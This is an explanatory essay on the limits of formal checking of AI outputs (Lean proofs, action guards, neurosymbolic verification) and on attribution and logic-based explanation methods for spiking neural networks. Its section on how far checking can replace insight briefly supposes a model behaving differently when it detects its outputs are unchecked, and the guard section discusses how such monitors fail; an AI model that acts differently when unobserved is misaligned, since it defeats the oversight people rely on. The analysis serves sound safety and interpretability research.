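Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

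In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers can meet, the theorem would be trivial to prove and Lean would accept the proof.

OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the main result.

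Writing the formal statement of a theorem can itself be hard. In June 2026 Fortnow advised readers of Computational Complexity not to attack P versus NP through Lean, because his field is "very messy to formulate technically". This autumn the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state. The Xena post reports that its writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the rarest groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

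The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect, because experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the other checks that volunteers completed within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some by different authors and in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. The volunteers ran these checkers on an exported, inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

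They also had to know what the proof assumed. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean accepts any further axiom that an author adds, and a result derived from an added axiom is only as reliable as that axiom. Mintpath's public code repository, *p-neq-np-lean*, offers a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP" that relies on two added axioms, described as classical results. P versus NP remains open, so the proof's successful compilation does not establish that P ≠ NP.

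Software verification has the same problem, but has no Mathlib to supply the statement to be proved. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and then proved that the code is correct for every possible input. If "correct" meant only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, a program that copies files without shrinking them would also pass. The engineer has to think to add a requirement about size, because Lean will not detect that it is missing.

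### A guard that blocks actions

The same approach can apply to actions. A guard, or shield, is software that checks each action a model proposes against a formal rule. In the driving system, a neural network might propose "go" while a detector checks whether a pedestrian is in front of the car. The guard would apply the rule "never go if there is a pedestrian" and either let the action through or replace it with "stop". Marra and colleagues contrast this with a training penalty such as the semantic loss, which only encourages compliance. A guard can also operate during training, so that a system can learn by trial and error without hitting pedestrians.

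A person can read the rule and a log of every action the guard blocked, but neither explains why the network output a command to keep driving or why the detector classified the road as empty.

The guarantee also depends on the detector. Suppose it misses 2% of pedestrians and the misses are independent. The chance that it detects all of the next 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore

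1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

When the detector misses a pedestrian, the guard applies its rule correctly to a false input and lets the car proceed. The detector could miss only about one pedestrian in 10,000 if the chance of at least one miss in 100 encounters is to stay below 1%.

A miss may not cause a collision, because the driving network may brake anyway. If the network wrongly proposes "go" in 1% of encounters, independently of the detector's misses, both fail together in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of encounters, or a 2% chance of at least one joint failure over 100 encounters. But if the network relies on the same detector, the guard and the network will tend to fail in the same encounters. Adding a second independent detector with the same miss rate, and stopping if either one reports a pedestrian, would cut the chance of at least one miss over 100 encounters from 87% to about 4%. Two detectors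 trained on the same images are unlikely to be independent, since both may overlook people in dark clothing.

Guarding software agents can be easier. To enforce a rule against deleting files outside one folder, the guard can read the file's location from the command and needs no detector, although it must also catch scripts that delete files indirectly. But a rule against sending confidential information requires something to judge what is confidential, and that will often be another neural network.

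Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. A guard that only forbids driving at a pedestrian checks one action. A guard that also forbids actions leading to an unavoidable collision may have to check whole sequences of actions. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million sequences, before counting what other road users might do. A stricter rule takes less computation to enforce but can make the car useless, because a car can satisfy "never go if there is a pedestrian" by never moving.

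### Verifying properties of learned concepts

A guard checks actions as they arise, whereas verification tries to prove in advance how a network will behave on a whole range of inputs. Engineers often state the property in terms of pixels, for example that no tiny change to a particular photograph alters the output. But nobody can write "there is a pedestrian on the road" as a formula about pixels. Neurosymbolic verification gets around this by using a trained network to define the concept. With a pedestrian detector D and a driving network F, the property might be

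for every image x: if D(x) > 0.5, then F(x) = stop

Verification software then either proves this or looks for an image that violates it.

The detector's mistakes carry over to the proof. If D misses a pedestrian, the condition is false for that image, so the car may drive on without contradicting the proof. If D mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian, the software may reject a network that correctly drives past it. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* therefore warns that a wrongly learned "pedestrian" concept makes such tools less trustworthy, and reasoning shortcuts can produce such a concept.

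If D is the system's own concept extractor, and the system's rules already require stopping whenever "pedestrian" is true, the property holds by construction, and proving it gives no evidence about whether the car stops for actual pedestrians. The proof is a real test when D is trained separately. If it succeeds and D finds 98% of pedestrians in representative images, engineers can expect the car to stop for at least about 98% of pedestrians in similar conditions. Testing F on the same images would be a simpler way to get such a figure, so the proof is most valuable when D is much better tested than F.

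Network size is another obstacle. The verification software that Paul and colleagues used scaled poorly to larger convolutional networks, and this kind of property involves two networks. When a full proof is infeasible, Marra and colleagues suggest settling for bounds on probabilities, proofs about single components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. They consider it an open question when guarantees about the components extend to the whole system.

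### How far checking can replace insight

The Riemann hypothesis can be cited as evidence that checking outputs makes insight into the model less necessary. The people who verified it allowed for malicious code and flaws in Lean, and still reached full confidence within a day. No sparse autoencoder or attribution graph has given comparable certainty about anything inside a model. Some experts already see little need to read the proofs. In *Why read proofs anymore?*, a dialogue on the blog Computational Complexity loosely based on a real dinner conversation, a colleague asks Fortnow if he wants to know whether the new theorems are correct, and he replies that they are "mostly Lean-verified".

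In the same dialogue, Fortnow says that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques, which a certificate does not teach. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas. But both mean understanding the proof, and neither suggests that mathematicians need to understand the model.

The opposing view is that these checks work only where someone can specify the desired property. Marra and colleagues point out that a system can provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user intended. Mathematics suits formal checking unusually well because a theorem's statement defines what counts as success. A rule such as "stop for pedestrians" can be formalised only by relying on a fallible detector, and nobody has formally specified considerate driving or honest advice.

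A check also covers only a single output or property. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is no evidence of how the same model would advise a patient, or of whether it would behave differently if it detected that its outputs were not being checked. Studying the model is a better way to answer such questions than checking its outputs. When a guard or proof checker works well, it is easier to forget how little of the model's behaviour it covers.

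## Reading spikes: attribution and internal structure in spiking networks

A spiking network usually contains no explicit rules or named concepts, so understanding one requires studying its units, as with a conventional network. Units that fire over time violate two assumptions behind most of the tools for doing this: that a unit has one value for each input, and that small changes to the input produce small changes in the output.

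### Where the information can be

Suppose a unit fires three times in ten time steps. If only the number of spikes matters, an interpreter can record the unit's activity as 3. But the three spikes can be arranged in 120 different ways, and the next unit may respond differently to each, because its membrane potential leaks away between spikes. The information may also lie in which units fire at the same step, in which case no single unit's spike train contains it.

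If a network's answer depends only on how many spikes each unit in the last layer fires, the exact timing of those spikes cannot affect it, though timing can still matter in earlier layers. The input can be converted into spikes in several ways. One common scheme gives brighter pixels more frequent spikes, while another gives every pixel a single spike and encodes brightness in its timing. Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, found that the choice of scheme noticeably affected which parts of the input mattered most.

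### The surrogate gradient

A spiking unit outputs 0 below its threshold and 1 above it. The slope of that function is zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where it is undefined. Gradient attribution would therefore give every input a score of zero, and training by gradient descent would fail for the same reason. Engineers get around this by keeping the real spike when they run the network and using a smooth substitute, the surrogate gradient, when they compute gradients. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, use

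slope = 0.3 × max(0, 1 − |V − θ| / θ)

where V is the membrane potential and θ the threshold. In the first section's example, a unit with a threshold of 1 reached potentials of 0.4, 0.76 and 1.084 in successive steps. The surrogate slopes there are 0.12, 0.228 and 0.275, whereas the true slope is zero each time.

At the second step, the surrogate predicts that raising V by 0.1 will increase the output by about 0.02, but the output doesn't change because the unit still doesn't fire. For a rise of 0.3, it predicts an increase of about 0.07, but the unit fires and the output increases by 1. The second prediction would fail Madsen and colleagues' faithfulness test at any tolerance below 0.93. Training can tolerate such errors because it needs only a roughly correct direction over many examples, but they matter more when explaining a single answer.

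The errors also build up with depth, since each layer multiplies in another approximate slope. Kim and Panda saw this when they adapted Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the image regions that influenced a classifier. In the early layers of a spiking network, the highlighting spread so evenly that it no longer picked out the object.

Bitar and colleagues still prefer gradients to measures of activity, because a gradient at least describes how the output depends on the input. They adapted two methods from conventional networks. One takes the surrogate gradient of the winning output with respect to each input spike. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the full one. They build this path by sampling the input spikes over time. Removing or inserting the highest-scoring pixels and spikes changed the network's accuracy in ways that confirmed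 these inputs were influential. Surrogate gradients can evidently rank inputs usefully even when the individual values are wrong.

### Weighting short intervals between spikes

Kim and Panda's own solution, the Spike Activation Map, needs no gradients. It relies on an observation from neuroscience, that spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. A neuron's score at time t is

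N(t) = Σ exp(−γ(t − t′))

where the sum runs over the neuron's earlier spikes at times t′, and γ sets how quickly their influence fades. The method counts the score only if the neuron also fires at time t. Adding up the scores of all the neurons that look at the same part of the image gives one heatmap per time step.

Two neurons can each fire three times, with the last spike at step 10, while one fires at regular intervals and the other fires in a burst.

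| Spike times | Score at step 10 with γ = 0.5 | Score at step 10 with γ = 0.105 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10 | 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.15 | 0.66 + 0.43 = 1.09 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 0.61 + 0.37 = 0.97 | 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71 |

The two neurons have the same spike count, but with γ = 0.5 the burst scores more than six times as high. With the second value of γ, which matches a membrane that keeps 90% of its potential at each step, the burst scores only about 1.6 times as high. The user can therefore partly control how heavily the map weights bursts.

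The score also ignores the neuron's connections. A burst counts equally whether the next layer gives it a large weight, a negative weight or none, and the map is the same for every possible answer. The map shows where the network is active, but that activity may not explain the network's answer.

Kim and Panda tested the maps on an 11-layer image classifier. They used Grad-CAM heatmaps from a conventional network as the reference and, for each image, took the time step at which the two maps agreed best. This measures how closely the map resembles an explanation of a different network, so it does not test faithfulness. Networks trained with surrogate gradients scored better than networks converted from conventional ones, and Kim and Panda concluded that the surrogate-gradient networks are more interpretable. Agreement also improved when they reduced the leak, but accuracy rose too, from 47.5%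 to 56.6%, so a poor map may simply come from a network that classifies poorly.

They also argue that the method shows spiking networks are more interpretable than conventional ones, because it cannot be applied to the latter. That claim seems too strong, since conventional networks have their own attribution methods and a specialised tool does not make the units any easier to understand. Bitar and colleagues later tested the maps by altering the input, and their gradient methods did better than existing alternatives for trained spiking networks.

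### Adding weights and silences

Temporal Spike Attribution, which Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, developed from the Spike Activation Map, takes account of the connections. It also treats the absence of a spike as information. At each step, a neuron's score N gains a fading contribution from every past spike and, in one version, loses a smaller one for every past step without a spike:

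spike at t′: + exp(−γ(t − t′))
no spike at t′: − (1/B) exp(−γ(t − t′))

B is the number of neurons in the layer. The method multiplies these scores by the weights, layer by layer, and then by the probability P that the network gives each class, which it computes from the membrane potentials of the output layer:

attribution = diag(N₁)W₁ × diag(N₂)W₂ × … × diag(P)

Here diag(N) is a matrix with the scores on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each neuron's score multiplies that neuron's outgoing weights.

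As an example, a network with two inputs and no hidden layer runs for three steps with γ = 0.5 and gives class A a probability of 0.7. The first input fires at the last two steps and has a weight of 0.8 towards class A. The second never fires and has a weight of −0.5. If only spikes count, the first input's score is 0.61 + 1 = 1.61, so its attribution is 1.61 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.90, and the second input's attribution is zero. If silences count too, the first input's attribution is 0.80 and the second's is −0.99 × −0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The second input's silence counts in favour of class A because a spike from it would have counted against.

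Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task with two sensors and on recordings from motion and contact sensors in two people's homes, where the task was to recognise activities such as sleeping or having breakfast. Networks with one to three layers classified the artificial data with 93–98% balanced accuracy and the home recordings with 50–52%, compared with 9% for always guessing the most common activity. To test whether the explanations were correct, Nguyen and colleagues altered the highest-scoring stretches of input one after another and measured how well the network still performed. A lower number means that performance fell sooner, so the explanation had found inputs that mattered.

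| Data and number of layers | Spike Activation Map | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | Temporal Spike Attribution with silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1 | 0.628 | 0.404 | 0.115 |
| Artificial, 2 | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.426 |
| Artificial, 3 | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.520 |
| Home sensors, 1 | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Home sensors, 2 | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 |
| Home sensors, 3 | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

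Adding the weights helped with one-layer networks but made little consistent difference in deeper ones. Including silences helped in all six cases. Part of that gain may come from the test, which inverts a stretch of input. Inverting a silence fills it with spikes, and a bedroom sensor that fires for ten seconds while someone is cooking may confuse the network for reasons unrelated to its original answer.

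In another test, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled every stretch with an attribution of zero and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same. It did in at least 95.7% of cases for the version with silences, compared with 55–74% for the Spike Activation Map. But that version gives almost every time step a nonzero score, which leaves little to shuffle. They also report that their explanations are smaller and more stable. Both measures use the raw size of the scores, so dividing every score by a thousand would improve them without changing which inputs rank as most important. The scores do shrink like this in deeper networks, because the method repeatedly multiplies numbers smaller than 1.

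The method still helps explain individual mistakes. In one example, the network predicted lunch when the resident was having breakfast. The explanation shows that an open cupboard counted towards both meals, but more towards lunch, and that a constant background input counted slightly more against breakfast. The Spike Activation Map, by contrast, cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

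Nguyen and colleagues knew of only two earlier major efforts to explain spiking networks: the Spike Activation Map and a method for one architecture with no hidden layers.

### Features and stand-in models

Attribution to the input does not reveal which features a network has learned. In 2025, De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues, in *SVEBI*, adapted a method from conventional networks to find them. In a convolutional network, a filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. The method records each filter's average activity on every training image and then searches for a small set of filters whose activity predicts the network's answers:

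minimise ‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖², with Σ|w| ≤ μ for each class

X holds the filter activities, L the predicted classes and W the weights that link filters to classes. A smaller μ selects fewer filters.

They applied this to a spiking version of VGG19, an image classifier, which identified 50 kinds of animal with 89.8% accuracy. Images that strongly activated the selected filters showed the fur patterns of tigers and zebras, the horned head of an ox, and sometimes an animal's usual surroundings instead of the animal. Switching off the selected filters lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of random ones. Some of that difference may be due to the filters' location, because about 80% of the selected ones were in the last of the 16 convolutional layers, and the random ones apparently were not matched by layer.

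De Laet and colleagues also built heatmaps from these filters and compared them with Bitar and colleagues' methods. On the animal photographs, inserting the pixels their heatmap ranked highest gave a score of 0.76, against 0.36 for integrated gradients (higher is better). In the deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels, integrated gradients did better, scoring 0.13 against 0.20 (lower is better). The heatmaps mark smooth patches, which suits the insertion test, whereas integrated gradients mark scattered pixels, which suits the deletion test.

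The readable filters are weak evidence about spiking itself. The network started from the weights of a conventional VGG19, so it may have inherited its detectors for fur and horns. Averaging over time also discards everything specific to spikes, so the evenly spaced train and the burst in the earlier example would get the same value. De Laet and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information.

Another option is to explain a non-spiking stand-in for the spiking network. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, a thesis from Auckland University of Technology, Jung maps a trained spiking network onto a non-spiking one and applies SHAP to the result. Such a stand-in is often called a surrogate model, which is unrelated to the surrogate gradient. On network traffic, the stand-in identified malicious features with up to 87% accuracy. On personal health data,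 it identified anxiety and diet as the main triggers of depression, in line with earlier findings.

This approach lets researchers use mature tools, but the explanation applies to the spiking network only to the extent that the two models work the same way. They may agree on every test case for different reasons, for example if anxiety and poor sleep always occur together in the data and each model relies on a different one. An explanation that agrees with medical knowledge is plausible, but the spiking network may still not have used those triggers. Researchers who trace circuits through replacement models have the same problem, and they check their results by intervening in the original network.

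### Neurons that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) looks for meaning in groups of neurons. Researchers in Greece and the United States took a method they had developed for mouse visual cortex and applied it to a spiking ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. The network sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes with 72.18% accuracy. It processes each image for four time steps, so the 10,000 test images give each neuron a record of 40,000 entries, each a spike or no spike.

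The researchers measured how often neurons in consecutive layers fired at the same step:

s = ½ [ (P_A − T_B) / (1 − P_A T_B) + (P_B − T_A) / (1 − P_B T_A) ]

P_A is the share of neuron A's spikes that coincide with a spike from B, and T_B is the share of time steps at which B fires. If both neurons fire at 10% of steps and 40% of their spikes coincide, s = 0.3 / 0.96 = 0.31. If 10% coincide, as expected by chance, s is 0. To rule out accidental matches, the researchers time-shifted the records 150 times and kept only pairs whose correlation was more than four standard deviations above the average for the shifted records.

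A neuron's functional ensemble consists of all the neurons in the previous layer that correlate positively with it. Between the last two layers, 13.9% of neuron pairs passed the threshold, which implies that ensembles there average roughly a thousand neurons.

A neuron almost never fired when few members of its ensemble fired together. On average, its chance of firing began to rise steeply once about 16% of the ensemble fired at the same time step, which happened only about 8% of the time. In the last layer, the more of a neuron's ensemble fired at once, the more closely the image's class resembled the one that the neuron responded to most. Class information was therefore concentrated in rare moments of coordinated firing, and averaging over all time steps would dilute it.

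The number of ensemble members that had fired was nearly enough to predict whether the neuron would fire, and knowing which ones had fired added little. This makes the ensemble simple to monitor, but the count does not show what the members detect, and the researchers did not try to name anything more specific than a preferred class.

All of this evidence is correlational. The neurons respond to the same images, so a neuron and its ensemble may fire together because both react to fur, without either driving the other. Many ensemble members have no direct connection to the neuron. Shuffling the trained weights did eliminate the characteristic response, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent ensembles. But shuffling also left fewer than 40% of neurons active in one pair of layers and fewer than 10% in another, so the ensembles may have vanished because so few neurons were active.

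The averages also make the pattern look more general than it is. In a check on the middle layers, 5,946 of perhaps 7,000 to 8,000 active neurons did not fit the standard response curve well enough to be included, compared with only 11 in the last layer. The researchers regard interventions as the next step. Silencing part of an ensemble during one of its rare events would show whether the neuron depends on it. Running the same analysis on a conventional ResNet-18 would show whether spikes have anything to do with the result, since any unit that sums its inputs and has a threshold might respond this way.

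### Moving one spike count at a time

Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, intervened directly on spike timing in a classifier that recognises 35 spoken commands. A model of the inner ear turns each recording into spikes, which the software counts in 5-millisecond bins for each of 140 frequency features. Dikmen took 100 recordings, 84 of which the frozen classifier got right, and tried every possible move of a single count to the bin before or after it, recording the classifier's answer each time. Each move left the total count and the frequency unchanged.

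| Effect on the answer | Moves |
|---|---|
| No change | 699,250 |
| Right to wrong | 5,157 |
| Wrong to right | 9,031 |
| One wrong answer to another | 11,632 |
| Total | 725,070 |

More moves corrected an error than caused one, so average accuracy rose by about half a percentage point. The harmful moves were concentrated in a few recordings. Of the 84 recordings that the classifier got right, 13 had at least one move that made it wrong, and five of those 13 accounted for 93% of the harmful moves. One recording had a single harmful move among 6,941.

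The complete record also allows a test of surrogate gradients. For each recording, Dikmen ranked the moves by how much the surrogate gradient predicted they would help the strongest rival answer. With an average of 100 moves per recording, this ranking found seven of the 13 fragile recordings, while random choice would find 7.6 on average. With an average of 1,000 moves, the ranking found 11 and random choice would average 10.3. Using the gradients for all 34 rival answers improved the first result only to eight. A search that recalculated the gradient after each step might do better, but a surrogate gradient that predicts which small change matters only about as well as chance is a weak basis for explaining why a particular spike mattered.

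The network often processed the recording differently even when its answer stayed the same. Of the moves that didn't change the answer, 88% changed the output of the network's last block, and the typical change was about 65% as large as the original activation. Among moves that affected the last block, the size of the change had almost no correlation with how much the correct answer's lead over the other answers shifted (a median of 0.05). A tool that highlights where activity differs most would therefore mostly highlight differences that don't affect the decision.

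Dikmen used activation patching to find out which internal changes mattered. For every move that changed the answer, Dikmen reran the altered recording but replaced one component's output with its value from the original recording. The network has two blocks, each with an attention path that combines information from the whole recording and a local path that looks at neighbouring moments. Averaged over the fragile recordings, restoring either path in the first block, or the attention path in the second, brought back the right answer for 91–93% of the moves that had changed it. Restoring the local path in the second block did so for 79%.

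These figures show that restoring any one of these components to its original state often recovers the answer. Because several different repairs work, the figures do not identify where the mistake began. The attention path in the second block had changed more than the local path, but after correction for multiple tests, there was no statistically significant difference in how often restoring each path recovered the answer.

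In two further networks in the study, the final readout limits what about the spikes can affect the answer, because it uses only spike counts over the whole recording and in four windows. In 89,176 cases for one network and 72,380 for the other, moving an input count changed the timing of last-layer spikes but none of these counts, so the answer could not change. Anyone explaining these networks can therefore ignore the order of last-layer spikes within a window, as is clear from the design alone.

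Persistent internal state can also cause problems that explaining a single input would never reveal. The published software for the speech classifier processes recordings in batches, and a data-arrangement error lets the membrane state of one recording affect another. Reversing the order of recordings within batches changed 531 of 9,981 answers. Keeping the recordings separate at the two affected stages eliminated the effect.

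### Whether spikes make units easier to read

Spiking units could be easier to interpret than continuous ones because they are binary and mostly silent. A binary unit has no weak activations to interpret. This helps because, in Cammarata's audit of a conventional language model, the share of units with one main function depended on how many weak activations were counted. But binary output also makes different inputs harder to tell apart. A unit with a threshold of 1 emits the same spike whether it receives 1.1 from a fur detector or 1.9 from a wheel detector. A continuous unit would at least output two different values.

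Binary units can also represent more features than there are units. Two units can produce three patterns with at least one spike (10, 01 and 11), which is enough for three features that never occur together. Each unit then responds to two of the features. If the features represented by 10 and 01 do occur together, the units produce 11, which is also the pattern for the third feature.

Sparse activity does not rule out such overlap either. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as a regime in which features far outnumber neurons, but far fewer features than neurons are active at once. A low firing rate is compatible with one feature per neuron or many. Shi and colleagues add that units can respond to unrelated things even in networks with capacity to spare. They also cite a finding that the inputs that most excite a random direction look about as coherent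 as those that most excite a trained neuron. A coherent set of examples is therefore weak evidence that a spiking unit has one meaning.

The degree of sparseness also matters. Korznikov and colleagues made an ordinary transformer easier to read by allowing only eight of 8,192 neurons to be active for each word. The spiking ResNet-18 averages about 0.07 spikes per neuron for each image, or more than 500 spikes in a layer of 8,192 neurons. Its training did not explicitly encourage sparseness, and no one has shown that this level of sparseness is enough to separate features.

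Searches found no test of superposition in a spiking network and no sparse autoencoder trained on one. The nearest result is in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer that analyses recordings from visual cortex. Individual features responded to particular stimuli and cell types, and removing them worsened specific predictions, but the transformer does not spike. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) treats superposition as a question for both neuroscience and AI, which makes it more surprising that the searches found no work on it in spiking networks.

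None of the studies described here compares how readable the units are in a spiking network and a conventional one with the same architecture, training data and accuracy. Dikmen states that the speech results do not show that spikes caused the effects. A matched comparison may exist elsewhere, and would not be hard to make. De Laet and colleagues' spiking VGG19 has the same layout as its conventional counterpart, and their method is adapted from one for conventional networks, so they could apply it to both networks and ask people to name the filters.

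There is no good evidence yet that spikes make individual units easier to understand, and having to track their timing makes some explanations harder. Binary activity helps more clearly with formal reasoning, because each spike can be a true-or-false variable in a logical formula. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) uses this encoding to compute explanations with a solver.

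## Exact logical explanations of small spiking networks

The strongest case that spikes can help with explanation comes from networks whose neurons either fire or stay silent and whose weights are all 0 or 1. Each neuron only counts spikes, so software can analyse the count exactly. Kar and colleagues trained such networks to recognise handwritten digits and computed abductive explanations of their outputs. These are the same kind of minimal, guaranteed explanation that Paul and colleagues computed for the Pac-Man puzzle.

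### A neuron as a formula

Kar and colleagues use a simpler neuron than the leaky one. Its potential does not leak away, and it returns to zero after every spike. At each time step, the neuron fires if

stored potential + incoming spikes ≥ threshold

where only spikes that arrive through connections of weight 1 count. To turn this into logic, they create one true-or-false variable for each neuron at each time step, and one equation that determines when the variable is true.

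Take a neuron with three inputs, a, b and c, all with weight 1, and a threshold of 2. With no stored potential, it fires exactly when

(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

If an earlier spike has left a potential of 1, one new spike is enough to make the neuron fire, and the formula becomes "a or b or c". Kar and colleagues prove that the full set of equations reproduces the network's firing exactly, so an explanation derived from them describes the network itself rather than a stand-in model.

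The method depends on the simplifications. With a leak of 10% per step, the potential from one spike would fall to 0.9, then 0.81, and the neuron's behaviour would depend on when each spike arrived. Kar and colleagues left out the leak because the translation into logic is easier without it.

### Dropping inputs one at a time

The search for an explanation starts with the values of all the inputs. For each input in turn, a solver checks whether the other remaining values still guarantee the output. If they do, the algorithm permanently drops that input.

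Suppose a and b fire, c is silent and there is no stored potential. The neuron then fires. The algorithm cannot drop a or b, because with only one of them known to fire, the count might be 1, which is below the threshold. It can drop c, since a and b reach the threshold on their own, so the explanation is "a and b fired".

If only a fires, the neuron stays silent, and the explanation is "b and c were silent", because a alone cannot reach the threshold. An explanation of a digit can likewise depend on dark pixels. If all three inputs fire, the explanation depends on the search order. Starting with a gives "b and c fired", while starting with c gives "a and b fired". Both are correct, so a user who sees one should not treat it as the only reason.

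Stored potential makes explanations shorter but less complete. Suppose a fired alone at the previous step and left a potential of 1, and now a and b fire. The algorithm can drop a and c and explain the new output spike by b's current spike alone. That explanation is correct for this stored potential but omits where the potential came from. If the earlier inputs could also vary, b's current spike would guarantee the output only if a had fired at the previous step and b and c had been silent, because a second spike at that step would have made the neuron fire and reset.

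Kar and colleagues compute the shorter kind, which explains the output spikes at one time step by the pixels at that step and accounts for earlier pixels only through the stored potentials. A network that processes an image for 16 steps would need 16 such explanations, and even together they would not trace the stored potentials back to the pixels that caused them.

### Hours, minutes and hundreds of pixels

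The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Networks with weights of 0 and 1 learned to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 9, and networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1 learned to distinguish all ten digits. With Poisson coding, in which pixels fire at random, brighter ones more often, test accuracy was 94–95% on three digits and 91–92% on ten.

| Weights | Digits | Hidden neurons | SAT solver, hours | SMT solver, seconds | Pixels in the explanation |
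|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 3 | 8 | 11.1 | 192 | 98 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 16 | 5.8 | 483 | 214 |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 32 | 10.7 | 491 | 164 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 10 | 32 | not reported | about 3,600 | 280 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 10 | 64 | not reported | about 2,800 | 432 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 10 | 128 | not reported | about 970 | 437 |

The figures are averages per explanation. Kar and colleagues trained two networks of each kind and size, one with Poisson coding and one that receives a single black-and-white image. They do not specify which of the two each row describes.

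A SAT solver handles only true-or-false formulas, so Kar and colleagues listed the combinations of inputs that reach each threshold. For a neuron with 20 connected inputs and a threshold of 10, there are 184,756 combinations of exactly ten inputs. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic, so a single inequality can replace the list. The long SAT solving times are partly due to listing these combinations. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes translations into true-or-false formulas whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs per neuron.

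The largest ten-digit network, with 128 hidden neurons, was also the fastest to explain, possibly because its explanation kept 437 pixels. The solver needs only one counterexample to keep a pixel but must prove that none exists to drop it, so keeping more pixels means fewer proofs.

### How hard is each check?

Kar and colleagues argue that their algorithm scales because the number of checks grows linearly with the number of inputs. An image of this size therefore needs at most 784 checks, but this doesn't limit how long each check takes. Goyal and Dutta (2026) prove in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that deciding whether a network of binary neurons can produce a given output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They build arbitrary logical formulas out of neurons in their proof, using a weight of −1 to express "not".

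In a network whose weights are all 0 or 1, an extra input spike can never silence a neuron at the same step if the stored potentials are fixed, so the network cannot express "not". Two runs are therefore enough to check a set of pixels, one with all the dropped pixels off and one with all of them on. The guarantee holds if every output neuron that should fire does so in the first run and every one that should be silent stays silent in the second. An explanation takes at most 1,568 runs of a tiny network, which a laptop could finish in seconds.

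So the three-digit networks did not need hours of SAT solving, or even minutes of SMT solving. Kar and colleagues themselves list monotone classifiers, in which raising an input can only push the output one way, among the models that are tractable to explain. The shortcut fails once weights can be −1, because a pixel may then excite one hidden neuron and inhibit another. The networks that learned all ten digits allow such weights, so the shortcut works only for the less capable networks.

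### The comparison with SHAP

Kar and colleagues also applied SHAP and counted a pixel as relevant if its score was far enough from zero. On average, 47% of the pixels counted as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer and could not have affected the output. The share was 57% with 10,000 samples, 46% with 100,000 and 37% with a million. An abductive explanation cannot contain such a pixel, because removing it would not break the guarantee.

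This is a serious error for anyone who uses SHAP without looking inside the network, but avoiding it doesn't require a solver. A pixel is unconnected if all its weights to the hidden layer are 0, so a program can find these pixels by reading the weights and exclude them before computing scores. The exact SHAP formula would also give them a score of zero, since adding them to any set of inputs never changes the output. The errors came from estimating the scores by sampling, which is why they became rarer as the sample grew. Their number also depends on the cutoff for relevance, which Kar and colleagues chose.

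A harder test would compare the two methods on connected pixels only, for instance by checking whether SHAP's highest-scoring pixels are enough to guarantee the output. Unconnected pixels are probably rare in the ten-digit networks, because their training sets a weight to 0 only if its underlying value is exactly zero.

### Exact but hard to use

Even the shortest average explanation, at 98 pixels, is long for a person to read. It leaves 686 pixels free, so the guarantee covers 2^686 images, almost none of which look like digits. Keeping the answer the same for all of them requires fixing many pixels that a person would not consider part of the digit.

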